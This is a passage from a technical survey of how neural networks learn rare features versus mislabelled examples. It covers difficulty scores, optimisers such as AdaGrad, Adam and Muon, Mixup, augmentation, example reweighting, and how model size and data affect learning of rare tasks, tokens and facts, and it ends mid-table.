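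The Omniglot test used the same character images as in training, so it shows that a network can reuse a memorised image in a new combination, but not that it can recognise the character in different handwriting. Zhou and colleagues also warn that mislabelled features can make composition worse. If the label in the example above had been 13, the network would learn a value of 6 for the character and get every later sum containing it wrong.

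### Why atypical and mislabelled examples look alike

Suppose the training set includes a white cow correctly labelled "cow" and a sheep mislabelled "cow". A network that relies on hide colour gives both pictures the same low probability of "cow", so both have the same high loss, and the network may fit each by its accidental details. The animals' shapes would distinguish them, but as long as the network doesn't use shape, no score based on its predictions can separate the two pictures before it starts to memorise them.

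Data augmentation can help because flipping or cropping a picture moves accidental details around but mostly preserves the animal's shape. This makes it harder for the network to fit the picture of the white cow using a scratch, while the cow's shape still matches that of thousands of other cows. The mislabelled sheep has the shape of a sheep, so extra copies only repeat the contradiction between its shape and its label.

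D'souza and colleagues tested this with their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 mixtures of typical, atypical and mislabelled examples. They built two versions of each mixture. In the first, the atypical examples were ordinary pictures that appeared once, while typical ones appeared twice. In the second, the atypical examples were those that a network trained on the rest of the data was least likely to classify correctly. The second version is closer to what this section means by "atypical", because showing a picture half as often does not make its features rare.

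Augmenting every picture separated the atypical examples from the mislabelled ones much better than plain training did. But the two groups began to overlap again late in training, which D'souza and colleagues attribute to the network memorising the wrong labels. They kept the groups apart throughout training with *targeted augmentation*, which meant augmenting all the pictures for the first three epochs (passes through the data), then only the 20% whose given labels had the lowest predicted probabilities.

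The effect on test accuracy was mixed.

| Atypical examples chosen by | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | None | 60.7% | 36.7% |
| | All pictures | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| | Targeted | 83.1% | 48.8% |
| Difficulty | None | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| | All pictures | 77.0% | 60.4% |
| | Targeted | 85.4% | 56.4% |

Targeted augmentation was best on CIFAR-10 but worse than augmenting everything on CIFAR-100, so separating the two groups in a ranking does not guarantee a more accurate network. The paper does not explain why the results differ. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class, so perhaps far more than 20% of its pictures benefit from augmentation.

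### Scores of example difficulty

Carlini and colleagues compared five ways to score how well the rest of a dataset represents an example:

- how small a change to the input alters the network's answer
- how much the answer changes after further training on other data
- how far separately trained networks agree
- how confident they are
- how strict a privacy limit the network can train under and still classify the example correctly

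The scores were strongly correlated on four image datasets, so any one of them mostly measures general difficulty. The examples on which they disagreed were more informative. Some did poorly under privacy limits but well on the other scores, including every handwritten 1 with serifs in the MNIST training set. These 1s are a rare subpopulation in which each example helps a network learn to classify the others. Other examples had confident, consistent predictions but did poorly under privacy limits and were easy to push into another class. They included clothes labelled "shirt" that looked like dresses or shorts, which the networks had apparently memorised as exceptions.

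The value of training on difficult examples depended on the dataset and its size. With only 5,000 training pictures, the most difficult MNIST digits gave nearly 99% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where many of the hardest pictures were ambiguous or mislabelled, examples of medium difficulty worked best and gave 77%. But with more than about 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, training on the most difficult ones gave better results than training on the most typical.

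Newer methods track each example throughout training. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start with the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when the network is uncertain. They show that a difficult but correctly labelled picture of a mole and a mislabelled one can have almost identical entropy curves. They therefore treat the entropy as positive when the prediction matches the given label and negative when it doesn't, then add it up over all epochs.

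For example, suppose the network assigns 70% probability to one class and 30% to another in each of ten epochs, so the entropy is 0.61 each time. If its prediction differs from a picture's label for four epochs and then matches it for six, the picture scores 6 × 0.61 − 4 × 0.61 = 1.2. If its prediction never matches the label, the picture scores −6.1. Without the signs, both pictures would score 6.1.

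Adding the signs raised the F1 score from 45.1% to 59.4% on skin images with 20% realistic label errors, where the best competing method reached 57.2%. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged pictures that really are errors. On CIFAR-100 pictures with real human labelling errors, the new method reached 81.4%, against 79.2% for the next best. The method still makes many mistakes, and these scores don't measure how many of the wrongly flagged pictures belong to rare subpopulations.

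The sign of the score helps distinguish mislabelled examples from difficult ones that the network eventually classifies correctly. A black cow starts with a probability of 0.5, so the network can learn to classify it correctly early in training. But the white cow starts out misclassified, like the mislabelled sheep. If the network never learns to use shape, the white cow's score can be as negative as the sheep's, and someone cleaning the dataset would delete its only white cow.

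*LiLAW* (2025), which learns how much weight to give easy, moderate and hard examples, faces the same ambiguity. Some of the images it weighted most heavily as hard were mislabelled, and the network increasingly predicted their true class. A correctly labelled white cow could also lead the network to confidently predict a class other than its label. According to *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026), heavy label noise distorts the representation as well as the labels, so methods based on either have trouble separating noisy examples from those of rare classes.

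Difficulty is also a poor indicator of labelling errors in the data used to train language models. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied data in which people had chosen the better of two answers, and found that training on the most difficult examples made models worse. To test whether wrong labels were the cause, the researchers reversed the labels of the most difficult 40%, but the models did no better. Reversing every label in a group helps only if more than half were wrong, so it is unlikely that most of these examples were mislabelled, but a large minority could have been.

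## Whether different training can recover rare features from the same data

If a different training method lets a network learn black hide from the same 50 pictures, a shortage of examples was not the only obstacle. The available methods change how far each weight moves, what the pictures look like, or how much each picture counts in training.

### Larger steps for rare features

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate η. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, introduced a method called AdaGrad for data such as text, where any one example contains few of the possible features and the rare ones are often highly informative. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of all its squared gradients so far, including the current one:

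w ← w − η·g/√(g_1² + g_2² + … + g²)

Suppose a network sees 10,000 examples one at a time. One feature appears in all of them and another in 1%, and each feature's gradient has size 1 whenever the feature is present. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the common feature's weight moves a total of 10,000η and the rare feature's weight moves 100η, a ratio of 100 to 1. AdaGrad moves a feature's weight by η/√k on its k-th appearance, which adds up to roughly 2η√m over m appearances. The common feature's weight therefore moves about 200η and the rare feature's weight about 20η, a ratio of 10 to 1.

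The ratio depends on the batch size. If each step uses the whole training set, the rare feature's gradient is 0.01 at every step, and dividing it by the square root of the sum of its squares so far cancels the 0.01. Both weights then move equally far as long as their gradients stay constant.

Duchi and colleagues also construct a sequence of examples on which plain gradient descent does very badly. It starts with a long run of examples that contain only one feature, and the learning rate shrinks during this run, as the usual guarantees require. If the rate has fallen to 0.01 when the other features start to appear, each of them must appear about 100 times before its weight reaches 1, while AdaGrad needs only one appearance.

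Adding AdaGrad to a standard method for training linear classifiers on about 800,000 Reuters news articles lowered the test error in all four categories, for example from 6.4% to 5.3% in one and from 3.7% to 3.5% in another. The data had some two million possible features, most of them absent from any given article, and nobody had to specify which were rare. But these figures are overall error rates, so they don't show that the gain came from rare features. On handwritten digits, with features that were not sparse at all, AdaGrad lowered the error from 10.8% to 6.6%, a larger gain than on most of the text, so some of its benefit must have nothing to do with rarity.

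### Adam and rare words

Adam, for years the default optimiser for language models, also divides by the size of past gradients, but it uses a running average, so the influence of old gradients fades. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, argue that rare words are a large part of why Adam works so well on text. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment. Each possible word or fragment is a class, and most classes are rare.

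They trained a small GPT-2 model and sorted the fragments by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the data. The Adam optimiser reduced the loss on all ten groups. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples for each step, made little or no progress on the rare groups. After 15,000 steps, its loss on the rarest tenth was higher than before training. The same pattern appeared on held-out text, so the model trained with Adam was not merely memorising the rare fragments.

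To test whether imbalance was the cause, they added about 10,000 new classes to the MNIST digits by stamping a small barcode in the corner of copied images. The ten original classes had about 5,000 images each, and the new ones had five. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. The barcodes were not hard to learn in themselves, since both methods brought the error close to zero within 200 steps when trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes were equally rare.

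A larger learning rate would not solve the problem. Suppose two classes with frequencies of 50% and 0.5% each have their own weight w and a loss of w²/2. Gradient descent minimises the average loss weighted by frequency, so each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηπ, where η is the learning rate and π is the frequency of the class. The common class limits η to about 2, because larger values make its weight overshoot. At η = 2, the common weight reaches its target in one step, while the rare weight covers 1% of the remaining distance per step and takes 69 steps to get halfway.

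Kunstner and colleagues analyze a simple classifier trained on data in which all examples of a class are identical. They prove that with gradient descent, the loss on a class falls as 1/(πt), where π is the class's frequency and t is training time, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. With *sign descent*, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the class's frequency.

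Gradient descent's difficulty with rare classes is a delay, as in the basic form of gradient starvation. In a small linear model, it eventually fitted every class, although the loss on the rarest classes dropped below its starting value only after 1,000 steps. The experiments also varied the frequency of classes, each of which has its own weights in the last layer, whereas black and brown cows belong to the same class and share those weights. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that gradient descent might also be slow to learn a filter for a rare background colour, but they did not test this.

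### Muon and rare facts

Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any gradient matrix is a sum of components, each linking one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output:

G = s_1·u_1v_1ᵀ + s_2·u_2v_2ᵀ + …

The singular value s_i is the strength of a component. Muon replaces every nonzero s_i with 1, so weak components move the weights as far as strong ones do.

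Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, studied how this affects facts stored in a language model. In their simplified model, one matrix links each question to its answer. Each fact has its own nearly separate component, which is stronger in the gradient the more frequent the fact is.

Suppose there are 10,000 facts and a fifth of them supply 80% of the training examples, so each frequent fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. A single training step just large enough to make the network 99% confident on the frequent facts must give them a logit of about 13.8. Under gradient descent, the rare facts get a sixteenth of that, or 0.86, so the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.02%, hardly better than the 0.01% of a random guess. Under Muon, both kinds of fact get about 13.8, so the network is about 99% confident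 on both. Wang and colleagues prove the general result and extend the part about Muon to many steps. Adam can learn the facts as evenly as Muon when the network encodes them in separate coordinates, but much less evenly when they share coordinates.

They also trained a transformer with 160 million weights on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly with SGD, Adam and Muon. Adam did better than SGD on the rare people, and Muon did substantially better than Adam. Most of that gain remained when they used Muon only for the matrices thought to store facts and Adam for the rest.

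Muon's advantage is smaller for a rare feature that shares its output with a common one. In the three-colour cow network, the last layer's gradient is a single row of three numbers, which has only one component. Muon therefore rescales all three numbers by the same factor, and the weight for brown hide still moves 99 times as far as the weight for black. Muon could separate the two in an earlier layer with many outputs.

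Experiments with images suggest that different training can sometimes recover rare features from the same data. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained a network on digits that had their usual colour 99% of the time. The optimiser Muon did better than two related optimisers on digits of the unusual colour, and all three were nearly perfect on the rest. Muon had a similar advantage on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which common classes had 20 times as many pictures as rare ones. In both cases the gap was largest early in training. In the paper's linear model, a simplified Muon and gradient descent end at the same solution, so Muon does better on rare classes only if training stops early.

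*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on imbalanced MNIST and found that Muon was more accurate on the rare groups. However, the study used a learning rate of 0.005 for every optimiser. The same learning rate can produce very different step sizes in Muon and AdamW, so part of the accuracy difference may come from that choice.

### The cost of learning everything at once

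An optimiser that speeds up the learning of rare features also speeds up the learning of accidental details, most of which are rarer still. Black hide appears in 50 pictures and a particular scratch in one. If both produce gradients of the same size in each picture where they appear, gradient descent moves the weight for black hide 50 times as far as the weight for the scratch. AdaGrad, run on one picture at a time, reduces that to about 7 times, and sign descent on the whole dataset moves the two weights equally far. Such methods narrow the gap in learning speed between brown hide and black hide, but they also narrow the gap between black hide and the noise.

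Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, looked for drawbacks of this kind. They added one pixel to each MNIST image, whose position revealed the digit, and then tested the networks on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon because its network learned the digit's shape before it learned much about the pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD favoured it, and Muon did better because it learned the shape at the same time. Whether learning features at equal speed helps therefore depends on whether the weaker feature is useful or misleading.

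In another of their experiments, a network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network found the common rule and got the unseen combinations right, while the Muon network memorised each training combination separately and failed on the unseen ones. A rare combination that follows a shared rule may therefore be easier to learn when the network learns the strongest pattern first.

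Batch size may determine which of these effects dominates. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that with small batches, gradient noise makes simplified Muon return to learning strong features before weak ones. The claim that Muon treats rare and common features equally therefore holds mainly for large batches.

### How Mixup links a rare feature to a common one

Mixup changes the training examples but not the optimiser. It trains the network on blends of two pictures, λ of one and 1 − λ of the other, and normally blends their labels in the same proportions. Zou and colleagues prove that, in their noise-fitting model, mixup can recover the rare feature that ordinary training misses.

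In that model, each hidden unit squares its response to a patch. Suppose a unit that supports "cow" responds to brown hide with strength a = 100 and to black hide with strength b = 1. In ordinary training, an example of a black cow increases b in proportion to its current value, so b grows slowly while it is small.

Suppose a brown cow and a black cow are blended with λ = 0.7, and their hides fall on the same patch. The unit's response to that patch is 0.7a + 0.3b, or 70.3. The gradient step pushes the unit towards the whole patch, in which black hide has weight 0.3, so the push on b is proportional to 0.3 × 70.3, or about 21, compared with 1 for an unblended black cow. Nearly all of the larger push comes from a, so as the unit learns brown hide, its response to black hide grows too.

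On average, blends of a black cow with a white sheep do little to link black hide to "sheep". Early in training, the network gives every picture a 50% probability of being a sheep. A blend that is 70% sheep has a target of 0.7, which pushes the units for "sheep" towards black hide with a strength of 0.2. A blend that is 30% sheep has a target of 0.3, which pushes them away with the same strength. Zou and colleagues train on every pair in both proportions, so the two pushes nearly cancel. When both animals are cows, the target is "cow" in both proportions, so both blends push the same way.

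By the end of this early phase, the network responds to the rare feature roughly ρ times as strongly as to the common one, where ρ is the share of examples with the rare feature. For 10,000 examples and Zou and colleagues' choice of ρ, this ratio is a thousandth. Even this weak response is enough to recognize a new black cow, because the new picture contains none of the noise from the training pictures. The black hide only has to outweigh the faint copies of common features elsewhere in the picture, which are a ten-thousandth as strong as the full features. After squaring, black hide counts about 100 times as much as one faint copy.

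The positive theorem shows that test error falls almost to zero at some point in Mixup training, whereas under ordinary training it always stays at about half of ρ or more. The data and the network are the same in both cases, so in this model the obstacle was the training method. The proof fixes λ, uses all n² pairs, and makes the same assumptions about the data as the negative result.

### When to stop Mixup

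Since the rare feature benefits from Mixup early in training, Zou and colleagues predicted that one could switch Mixup off partway through. The network would retain the rare feature, because later gradient steps only strengthen it, and would learn the common feature better without the blending.

Their experiments on synthetic data supported this. When they stopped Mixup halfway through training, the response to the common feature rose and the response to the rare feature did not fall. Mixup therefore weakens the response to common features while it is running, but stopping it reverses at least some of that effect.

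One CIFAR-10 experiment stopped Mixup at several points in a 200-iteration schedule. Without other augmentation, a ResNet-18 was substantially more accurate when Mixup stopped at iteration 125 than when it ran to the end. With flipping, cropping and weight decay added, stopping at iteration 150 beat full Mixup on all four networks tested. The improvement was clearest for the two simpler networks, LeNet and VGG16.

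These experiments measured accuracy on all of CIFAR-10, so they show that early Mixup is useful but not that it taught the networks rare features. Mixup worked about as well when the pictures and the labels were blended in different proportions, for instance 0.7 for the pictures and 0.8 for the labels. This counts against the usual explanation that Mixup works by making the network behave linearly between examples.

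Mixup can be used without knowing which features are rare, but this also means it doesn't distinguish useful rare features from wrong labels. For example, if a black cow is labelled "sheep", Mixup blends it with real sheep, which encourages the network to associate black hide with "sheep".

### Augmentation that changes how often a feature appears

If 90% of the cows in a training set face left, "facing right" is a rare view. Flipping each picture with a probability of one half makes both views equally common. In *Understanding neural network training from the perspective of feature learning*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues argue that this kind of data augmentation changes which features contribute most to the gradient, whereas the usual account is that it teaches a network to ignore changes such as flips.

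One test used part of the CIFAR-10 training set plus one fixed, randomly flipped and cropped copy of some pictures. Each copy helped nearly as much as a new picture, although a network can hardly learn to ignore all flips and crops from a single copy. Overall, basic augmentation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 90% to 96% and that of a small vision transformer from 75% to 86%.

Zou and colleagues developed their theory of Mixup for features such as a cow's hide colour, which flipping an image does not change. Recolouring a brown cow black would work, but someone would first have to know that some hide colours are rare and that colour is irrelevant to the label. If the task were to tell breeds apart by colour, the same recolouring would make the label wrong.

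Yet ordinary augmentation may also help the network learn black hide by making noise harder to learn. In Zou and colleagues' model with 10,000 examples, the network learns the noise in one example at a rate of 0.01 and the rare feature at 0.001, so it fits the noise first. Suppose cropping and shifting produce 20 versions of each picture, and the noise in one version barely overlaps with the noise in another. Each version then appears a twentieth as often, so the network learns its noise at a rate of 0.0005. Black hide looks the same in every version, so the network still learns it at 0.001 and fits it before the noise.

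Shen and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of cats and dogs with an artificial pattern added. Moving the pattern to a random position made it harder to learn, as their theory predicts. Real noise in overlapping crops of a photograph is far from independent, so 20 crops would probably slow the learning of noise by much less than a factor of 20.

### Giving rare examples more weight

The most direct remedy is to count each rare example more than once, by copying it or multiplying its loss. In the cow pictures, giving each black cow a weight of 99 makes the slope for black hide as large as the slope for brown hide at the start of training.

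Giving the black-cow pictures a larger weight helps the network learn black hide when black hide competes with brown hide. When it competes with the noise in those pictures, even a weight of 99 doesn't change the outcome, because it multiplies the growth rates of both by the same factor. The network fits the pictures sooner, but still by using their noise. Training on exact copies of the pictures has the same problem, which augmented copies partly avoid.

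Someone also has to find the rare examples, and Paterson and colleagues developed a score for this. For each neuron in the layer before the output, they counted how many training pictures of a class activated it. A new picture's score is the share of those counts belonging to the neurons it activates, so a low score means it activates neurons that are seldom active for its class. They showed 20 volunteers, working in nine groups, the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring pictures of a class and asked how the two sets differed. Eight groups noticed the triangular fours and six noticed the light-coloured cats.

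Adding 1,000 copies of triangular fours reduced their number among the 25 lowest-scoring test fours from eight to four. For sevens with a bar, 1,000 copies had no such effect. It took 4,000, by which point nearly half of all the sevens in the training set had a bar. Paterson and colleagues did not report whether the network then classified these digits more accurately. For the cats, they reported that overall accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.3%, but they had added 705 new pictures of light-coloured cats, so that result doesn't show whether a network can recover a feature from the same data. Most of the improvement was on dogs, and the number of misclassified cats only fell from 224 to 222.

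The best weight for a rare class may be smaller than the inverse of its frequency. Kunstner and colleagues trained with SGD and weighted each class by either 1/π or 1/√π, where π is the class's frequency. Weighting by 1/π did not help on some problems, because extreme weights change the objective so much that reducing the weighted loss need not reduce the original loss. Weighting by 1/√π consistently improved on plain SGD. It gives a class that is 100 times rarer 10 times the weight, which reduces the imbalance from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1, the same ratio as with AdaGrad.

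Other methods weight whole groups, such as blond men in the celebrity photographs. Group DRO, which needs group labels, increases the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Retraining only the last layer worked about as well, so this weighting probably mainly changes how the network uses its features.

An older experiment on typicality had less clear results. Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016), in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, trained AlexNet with more weight on either typical or atypical images and tested it on both kinds.

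| Test pictures | Loss function | More weight on typical | More weight on atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | Hinge | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Atypical | Softmax | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| Typical | Hinge | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Typical | Softmax | 77.1% | 80.4% |

Giving atypical pictures more weight worked better in all four comparisons, including those on typical test pictures, so it did not visibly hurt performance on common cases. But when Saleh and colleagues measured typicality separately within each class, each approach did better in two of the four. Their pictures were also atypical for many reasons, and a rare feature is only one of them.

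### Why weighting amplifies wrong labels

Without group labels, one can train a network for a few epochs, find the examples it has not yet learned, and give those more weight in a second round. This favours examples with rare features, but also mislabelled examples, because networks are slow to learn both.

Suppose that after a few epochs, the network has learned everything in the cow-and-sheep set except 50 black cows and 100 mislabelled pictures of ordinary animals. Counting each of these 150 pictures 20 times raises the share of black cows from 0.5% to 7.8% and the share of wrong labels from 1% to 15.6%.

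Selecting misclassified images can also miss rare features. Light-coloured cats dominated the 25 cats with the lowest scores, but they did not stand out when Paterson and colleagues looked at 25 misclassified cats. A method that duplicates misclassified images would therefore have boosted light-coloured cats less than their rarity warranted.

Even when the groups are known, giving a rare group more weight also gives its wrong labels more weight. If the black-cow group has a weight of 99, one black sheep wrongly labelled "cow" counts as much as 99 ordinary pictures. Methods that focus on the group with the highest loss may keep adding weight to the group with the least reliable labels, because its loss stays high until the network memorises the wrong ones.

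### Why weighting can stop mattering

A large network can usually fit every training example however the examples are weighted, so weighting mainly affects how soon it fits them. Suppose only the network's weight on black hide can reduce the loss on black cows. With the usual classification loss, the logit for a black cow grows roughly as the logarithm of (example weight × frequency × training time). Multiplying the example weight by 99 therefore adds at most about ln 99 = 4.6 to the logit. Early in training, that can move the network from uncertain to nearly certain, but once the unweighted logit has reached 15, raising it to 19.6 changes no answers.

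Giving some examples more weight can also lose its effect when features compete. Vasudeva and colleagues cite the known result that, on data a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent eventually approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the closest examples lie, not on how much each example is weighted, so with enough training the weighted and unweighted classifiers approach the same boundary. This partly applies to deep networks, even though they are not linear, because once an example's loss is close to zero, its gradient is small even when multiplied by a large weight.

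Weighting keeps more of its effect if training stops before the network has fitted all the training examples, or if weight decay keeps the logits small. Stopping early also gives the network less time to memorise mislabelled examples that were given extra weight. But it can leave the rare examples unlearned, and choosing when to stop requires held-out examples that contain the rare feature.

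## Whether larger models and more data bring in rare features

If a network still misses black cows after changes to its training, one can make it larger or collect more pictures. People often call both "scaling", but the two work differently. A larger network may learn rarer features from the same 10,000 pictures. More data may help a network of the same size, because a million pictures with the same proportions contain 5,000 black cows instead of 50. A further claim is that a network of a given size never learns some features, however long it trains. One cannot test these claims separately by comparing successive commercial models, because developers usually increase size and data together.

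A standard formula gives the average loss of a language model with N weights, trained on D tokens (words or word fragments):

L = L_0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

L_0 is the loss that no model can remove, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. With unlimited data the last term disappears but A/N^α remains, so the formula implies that more data alone cannot remove this part of the loss at a given model size. Huang and colleagues use α = 0.46, which means a model ten times as large has about a third as much of this remaining loss. The formula describes only average loss, so it doesn't show that rare features account for the remainder, and it may not hold in the limit of unlimited training.

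### Invented tasks in language models of five sizes

Huang and colleagues tested their theory outside linear networks by training OLMo models of five sizes, with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights. The models differed mainly in width, from 64 to 4,096 dimensions. The researchers trained them on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, in about 50,000 batches.

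The frequency of a natural task in such text is hard to measure, so the researchers invented two tasks and inserted them at chosen frequencies. They picked 100 random tokens from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and must predict a third token that indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the addition task, it must predict the token whose value is the sum of the two values, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. For example, if "river" is 70 and "lamp" is 45, the answer is the token with value 15.

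Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. The ordinary meanings of the words give no clue to their values. A model can therefore do well on the test pairs only by working out the hidden structure from the training pairs, though it could lower its training loss by memorising them.

The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly from a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run contains about 5,000 examples, an average of one per training pair.

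Larger models learned the rare tasks much better, in both training loss and test accuracy. On the addition task, *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples first and gets new ones right only much later, appeared only in larger models that saw the task more often in training. The models learned tasks in order of frequency. The comparison included two natural tasks, one of which was completing "it has increased from 30 to" with a larger number.

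The effect of model size depended on how rare the task was. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of different sizes with the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the comparison task, though larger models needed less data to reach it. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off one after another, while the larger models' loss continued to fall. Larger models also reached a lower loss for the same amount of computation.

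This is direct evidence that size can limit which rare tasks a language model learns. But the small models, which plateaued within 50,000 batches, might have learned the task with more training, since grokking shows that long plateaus can end. The much longer runs that showed no late learning used only the linear model.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the hidden order inside the models. In a model that had clearly learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer encoded each token's place in the order. When they replaced a token's position along that direction with another token's, the answer changed as predicted 96% of the time. This feature emerged faster in larger models and in models that saw the task more often.

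The search covered only the 50 directions in which the activations varied most, and a rare feature can lie outside them. However, 50 directions cover most of the smallest model's 64 dimensions and very few of the 2,048 in the model with 1 billion weights. The restriction is therefore more likely to understate the advantage of larger models than to create it.

### Gaps between examples

In the linear model, narrow networks forgot a rare task between widely spaced examples. To test whether language models do too, Huang and colleagues inserted one comparison example per batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. The total number of examples and their share of the data stayed the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task, so what a model learns depends on more than the number of examples and their share of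 the data.

Every 100 batches, they also measured gradients in the runs with 100 examples. For a set of neurons important to the task, they computed the gradient over all 10,000 pairs and compared its direction with that of each training batch's gradient, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In batches that contained the task, the similarity averaged 0.08 in the model with 1 billion weights and 0.04 in the one with 300 million. In the model with 20 million weights, it varied widely from batch to batch.

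The part of the gradient that came from ordinary text had a similarity to the task direction of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-weight model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-weight model. Ordinary text therefore disturbed these neurons much less in the larger model.

This fits the account of interference but does not test all of it. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a gradient, so these figures cannot show whether updates for common tasks become weaker once a large model has learned them. A positive similarity would also mean that a step on ordinary text helps the rare task at that moment. The wide swings in the small model are better evidence of interference than its average.

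Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger language models or models trained on far more data than usual for their size. They chose task frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so extremely rare tasks may behave differently. In their language models, they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

The design has two other limitations. All five model sizes started from the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. A lower frequency also meant fewer examples, so the main comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

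### Rare tokens come last

The average loss of a language model falls so smoothly that it seems to learn everything a little at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages while a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, dropped within a short interval and then levelled off again. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

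loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is the *learning time*, when the drop is half complete. The drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had later ones, so the average of the drops was a smooth curve.

Frequent tokens were learned much earlier on average than rare ones. Factors besides rarity also mattered, since tokens that depend on a long stretch of earlier text were learned late, as were tokens in code and explicit reasoning. A common word can be hard to predict if the clue to it is a rare pattern.

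Wang and colleagues found the same stepwise pattern when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model instead of training time. To compare sizes, they trained 60 models, with roughly 400 million to 6 billion weights, on 10 billion tokens each. Individual tokens became predictable at particular model sizes, which fits the first claim about scale. However, they measured the link with token frequency over training time, not across model sizes, so it is only an inference that the additional tokens larger models learn to predict are the rarer ones.

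The S-shaped curve assumes one main transition, but real token losses are noisy and sometimes rise again. The learning times were still useful for prediction. Giving more weight to text whose tokens a model was due to learn next made the loss on held-out text fall 11% faster. The average loss can therefore fall steadily while the model makes almost no progress on many rare tokens.

### Rare words

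Tests of grammar and vocabulary mostly use common words, so they reveal little about rare ones. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from the words in a model's own training text. In its test of meaning, two correct sentences exchange their rare words. For example, "The oryx drank from the river" and "The codeine eased his pain" become "The codeine drank from the river" and "The oryx eased his pain". The model passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability than the altered ones, and guessing gives 50%. Two other tests use wrong word forms and wrong grammatical agreement.

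They tested eight types of model, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. All had about 125 million weights. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was on the rarest words in each test than on words that appeared at least 512 times.

| Training text | Meaning | Word form | Agreement | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 31.9 | 19.9 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
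| 100 million words | 29.1 | 17.5 | 7.9 | 16.3 |

The combined score fell steadily as words became rarer in every model, but it stayed above chance even on words seen only once. Models also differed more on rare words. On the meaning test with 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst model was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common. Factors other than model size and the amount of data therefore also matter for rare words.

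Among words that appeared the same number of times, models generally learned those in the larger corpus better, even though they made up a smaller share of the text. A word that appears four times in 100 million words has a tenth of the share of one that appears four times in 10 million. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model learns more about the surrounding words from a larger corpus, so each appearance of a rare word is more informative. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups of models were tested on different words.

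More data hurt one of their models, which treated every word as a single unit. Its accuracy on the meaning of words seen once was above chance with the smaller corpus but fell to chance with the larger one. They suspect that the model forgot these words because it had too little capacity for the extra data. Models that split words into pieces did not have this problem, perhaps because they could reuse pieces learned from other words, much as Zhou and colleagues' networks reused memorised images.

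### Rare facts in recent models

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) showed that models answered questions about rarely mentioned people and things much less accurately. As Algayres and colleagues recount, the paper also found that larger models did better on rare facts when the amount of data stayed the same. Researchers usually took this to mean that small models lacked the capacity to store rare facts.

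More recent models still find rare facts harder than common ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of long answers about well-known and obscure entities. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on well-known entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones. Smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on well-known entities as on obscure ones.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) also measured recall, the share of known facts that a model produces. It ranked entities by how many statements a reference source records about each.

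| Model | Recall, least popular 62% | Recall, next 33% | Recall, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
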